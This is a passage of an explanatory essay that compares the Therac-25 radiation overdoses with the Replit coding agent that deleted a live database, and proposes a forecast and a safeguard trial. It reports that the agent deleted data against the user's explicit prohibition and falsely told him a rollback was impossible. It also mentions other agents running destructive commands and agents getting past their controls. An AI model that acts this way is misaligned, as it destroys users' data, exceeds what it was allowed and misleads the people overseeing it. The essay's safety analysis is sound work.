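| people died or suffered injuries | yes | no | negative |
| a programmer wrote the rules the software followed | yes | no, a trained model chose the commands | negative |
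| the user had forbidden the action | no | yes | negative |
| investigators found faults in the software | yes | unknown | neutral |
| the same product did similar harm again | yes | unknown | neutral |
| number of uses without harm | unknown | unknown | neutral |

In February 1986 AECL falsely told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that its machine could not have given an overdose and that there had been no other incidents. The Replit agent falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the database by rolling it back to an earlier state, but Fortune reports that he recovered the data himself.

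The cause of the deletion is harder to establish. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", but this is weak evidence. Williams and Yampolskiy compare explanations from AI systems to those of people whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated. One hemisphere will confidently explain what the other did, even when it lacks the necessary information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers keep records for investigators, covering an agent's activity, design and tools, but public reports rarely include such records.

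### Turning the comparison into a forecast

A forecaster could use the two cases to make a prediction with these parts:

- **Population:** coding agents that can delete a live database and have no independent safeguard against doing so.
- **Outcome:** at least one of them deletes a customer's live data without permission.
- **Date:** between 1 January and 31 December 2027.
- **Source of resolution:** the AI Incident Database as it stands on 30 June 2028. Two people separately check whether an entry meets the description, and a third decides if they disagree.

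The outcome uses the word "deletes" because the sources disagree about whether the Replit data were permanently lost. The machine-written summary in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss, which contradicts Fortune. The software engineer Vanlightly writes that Lemkin recovered the data with the rollback that the agent had called impossible. Whether a forecast of "permanent loss" came true could therefore depend on which source is used.

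This forecast has a good chance of coming true, but the evidence for it comes mainly from recent agent failures. A few days after the Replit incident, Vanlightly read another report that Google's Gemini CLI agent had deleted a user's files. Kumar and colleagues also found cases of agents running destructive commands when nobody was attacking them. Someone who had never heard of the Therac-25 could make the same forecast with about as much confidence.

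The forecast also would not test whether safeguards matter, because it covers only agents without them. Agents with safeguards might delete just as many databases. A hosting company could test this better by adding an independent safeguard to a randomly chosen half of its customers' projects and comparing the number of unauthorised deletions in each half over a year. The company would also have to record blocked attempts, in case agents behaved differently when a safeguard was present.

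Dropping the three shared properties one at a time helps show which ones matter. We can drop false information first, because users receive it only after something has gone wrong, so it cannot help anyone identify a dangerous system beforehand, though it may make recovery harder.

Software does not have to be in control either. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, accidentally deleted a live database while trying to repair its backup copy. The engineer chose the command without any AI system involved, and the company permanently lost about six hours of data.

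Dropping the requirement that cases lack an independent safeguard makes more difference because it adds the Therac-20 as a case. After the Therac-25 accidents, users learned that this older machine's software had related faults. Leveson and Turner attribute the absence of injuries from the Therac-20 to its hardware interlocks. The comparison is imperfect because the Therac-20 also depended less on its computer. It is still better evidence than another similarity between the Therac-25 and Replit would be, because it shows related faults with and without the safeguard.

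It is also necessary to add systems that lacked the safeguard and did no known harm. AECL installed eleven Therac-25s, and the six overdoses happened at four clinics. If each of these clinics had one machine, seven others had no known overdose. Some Therac-25s had run since 1983, apparently without incident. Nobody has published a count of similar coding projects, so the last two rows of this table use invented numbers:

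| Systems without an independent safeguard | Number | Known harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| four Therac-25s and the Replit project | 5 | 5 | 100 per cent |
| plus the other seven Therac-25s | 12 | 5 | 42 per cent |
| plus 1,000 coding projects without known harm | 1,012 | 5 | 0.5 per cent |
| plus 100,000 such projects instead of 1,000 | 100,012 | 5 | 0.005 per cent |

The comparison therefore does not support even a rough accident rate, because the share of cases with accidents can fall from 100 per cent to almost zero as more accident-free cases are counted. Even with a complete count, combining the two technologies in one rate would be doubtful, since one machine may treat many patients and one project may run many commands.

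The Therac-25 overdoses support a conditional warning. If software can do serious harm and nothing outside it can block the harmful step, many different errors can lead to that harm. The warning applies to AI agents even if their errors are of a different kind from the Therac-25's. Investigators traced some of the overdoses to coding mistakes, but Leveson and Turner note that most computer-related accidents have other causes, such as requirements that overlook a possible situation. An agent's owner does not need to know which error will come next, or how often errors will occur, to decide that the agent should not have permission to delete live data.

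The Therac-25 accidents give a reason to distrust narrow repairs. After one of these radiation therapy machines overdosed a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a small switch, changed it and told users that the machine was safer. Leveson and Turner report that the Yakima machine received this modification in September and overdosed a patient in December. In 1987 AECL recalled the machines and added hardware safeguards against software errors. Similarly, a developer who trains an agent to respect the words "code freeze" may fix the Replit failure, but the agent could still delete a database for some other reason.

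A system with a safeguard may still be unsafe. Leveson observes in *The Therac-25*, a look back after thirty years, that software often controls the remaining hardware backups, so one software error might defeat both the software controls and the backups. AI agents add another problem because they can get past safeguards themselves. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had got past the controls on them, whereas the Therac-25's software never searched for a way around an interlock. The Therac-25 is a good reason to ask whether an agent has an independent safeguard, but engineers have to test the safeguard against the agent itself to find out whether it will hold.
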